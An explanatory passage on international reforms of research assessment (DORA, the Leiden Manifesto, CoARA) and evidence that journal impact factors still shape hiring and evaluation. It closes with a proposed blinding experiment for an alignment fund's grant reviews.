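Complaints about the misuse of research metrics led to three international statements. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of cell biologists, is mainly about the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. It recommends that funders and universities not use this average to judge individual articles or researchers. A few papers usually collect most of a journal's citations, so the average is a poor guide to any single paper.

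The Leiden Manifesto of 2015, which Rafols wrote with four others, has a broader set of ten principles. Under these principles, numbers should support expert judgement without replacing it, and evaluators should judge an organisation against its own mission. They should also protect locally relevant research, which the large databases often miss, as they did with rice research. Finally, evaluators should anticipate how people will respond to an indicator, the lesson many drew from Australia.

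The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment followed in 2022, and its signatories formed the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). They promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, especially peer review, and to publish plans for changing their procedures. The agreement gives the earliest signatories until the end of 2027 to show progress, so it is too soon to judge the results.

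In 2021, Utrecht University announced that it would stop using impact factors in hiring and promotion. A group of Dutch academics objected that this would make decisions more arbitrary, a reasonable concern given how often reviewers disagree. *Using a balanced approach to bibliometrics* (Butler, 2008) described a compromise that Australia was then planning, in which expert panels would draw on quantitative measures. A new government cancelled the plan before it took effect.

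Evidence from a larger group of universities is less encouraging. In 2019, McKiernan and colleagues examined the written rules for promotion and tenure at 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Forty percent of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or a close equivalent. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least some of their documents. The practice was therefore still common several years after the San Francisco Declaration, although we can't tell whether the declaration reduced it because there are no comparable earlier figures.

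Changing the written rules may not be enough. In the British assessment of 2008, journal rank predicted the results even though the rules gave it no formal role. Some of that correlation may have arisen because good departments publish in good journals, but the journ

names may also have influenced reviewers. An alignment fund could test for this influence by removing the names of journals, conferences and employers from a random half of its applications, then checking whether applicants from outside the best-known institutions score differently in the two halves.
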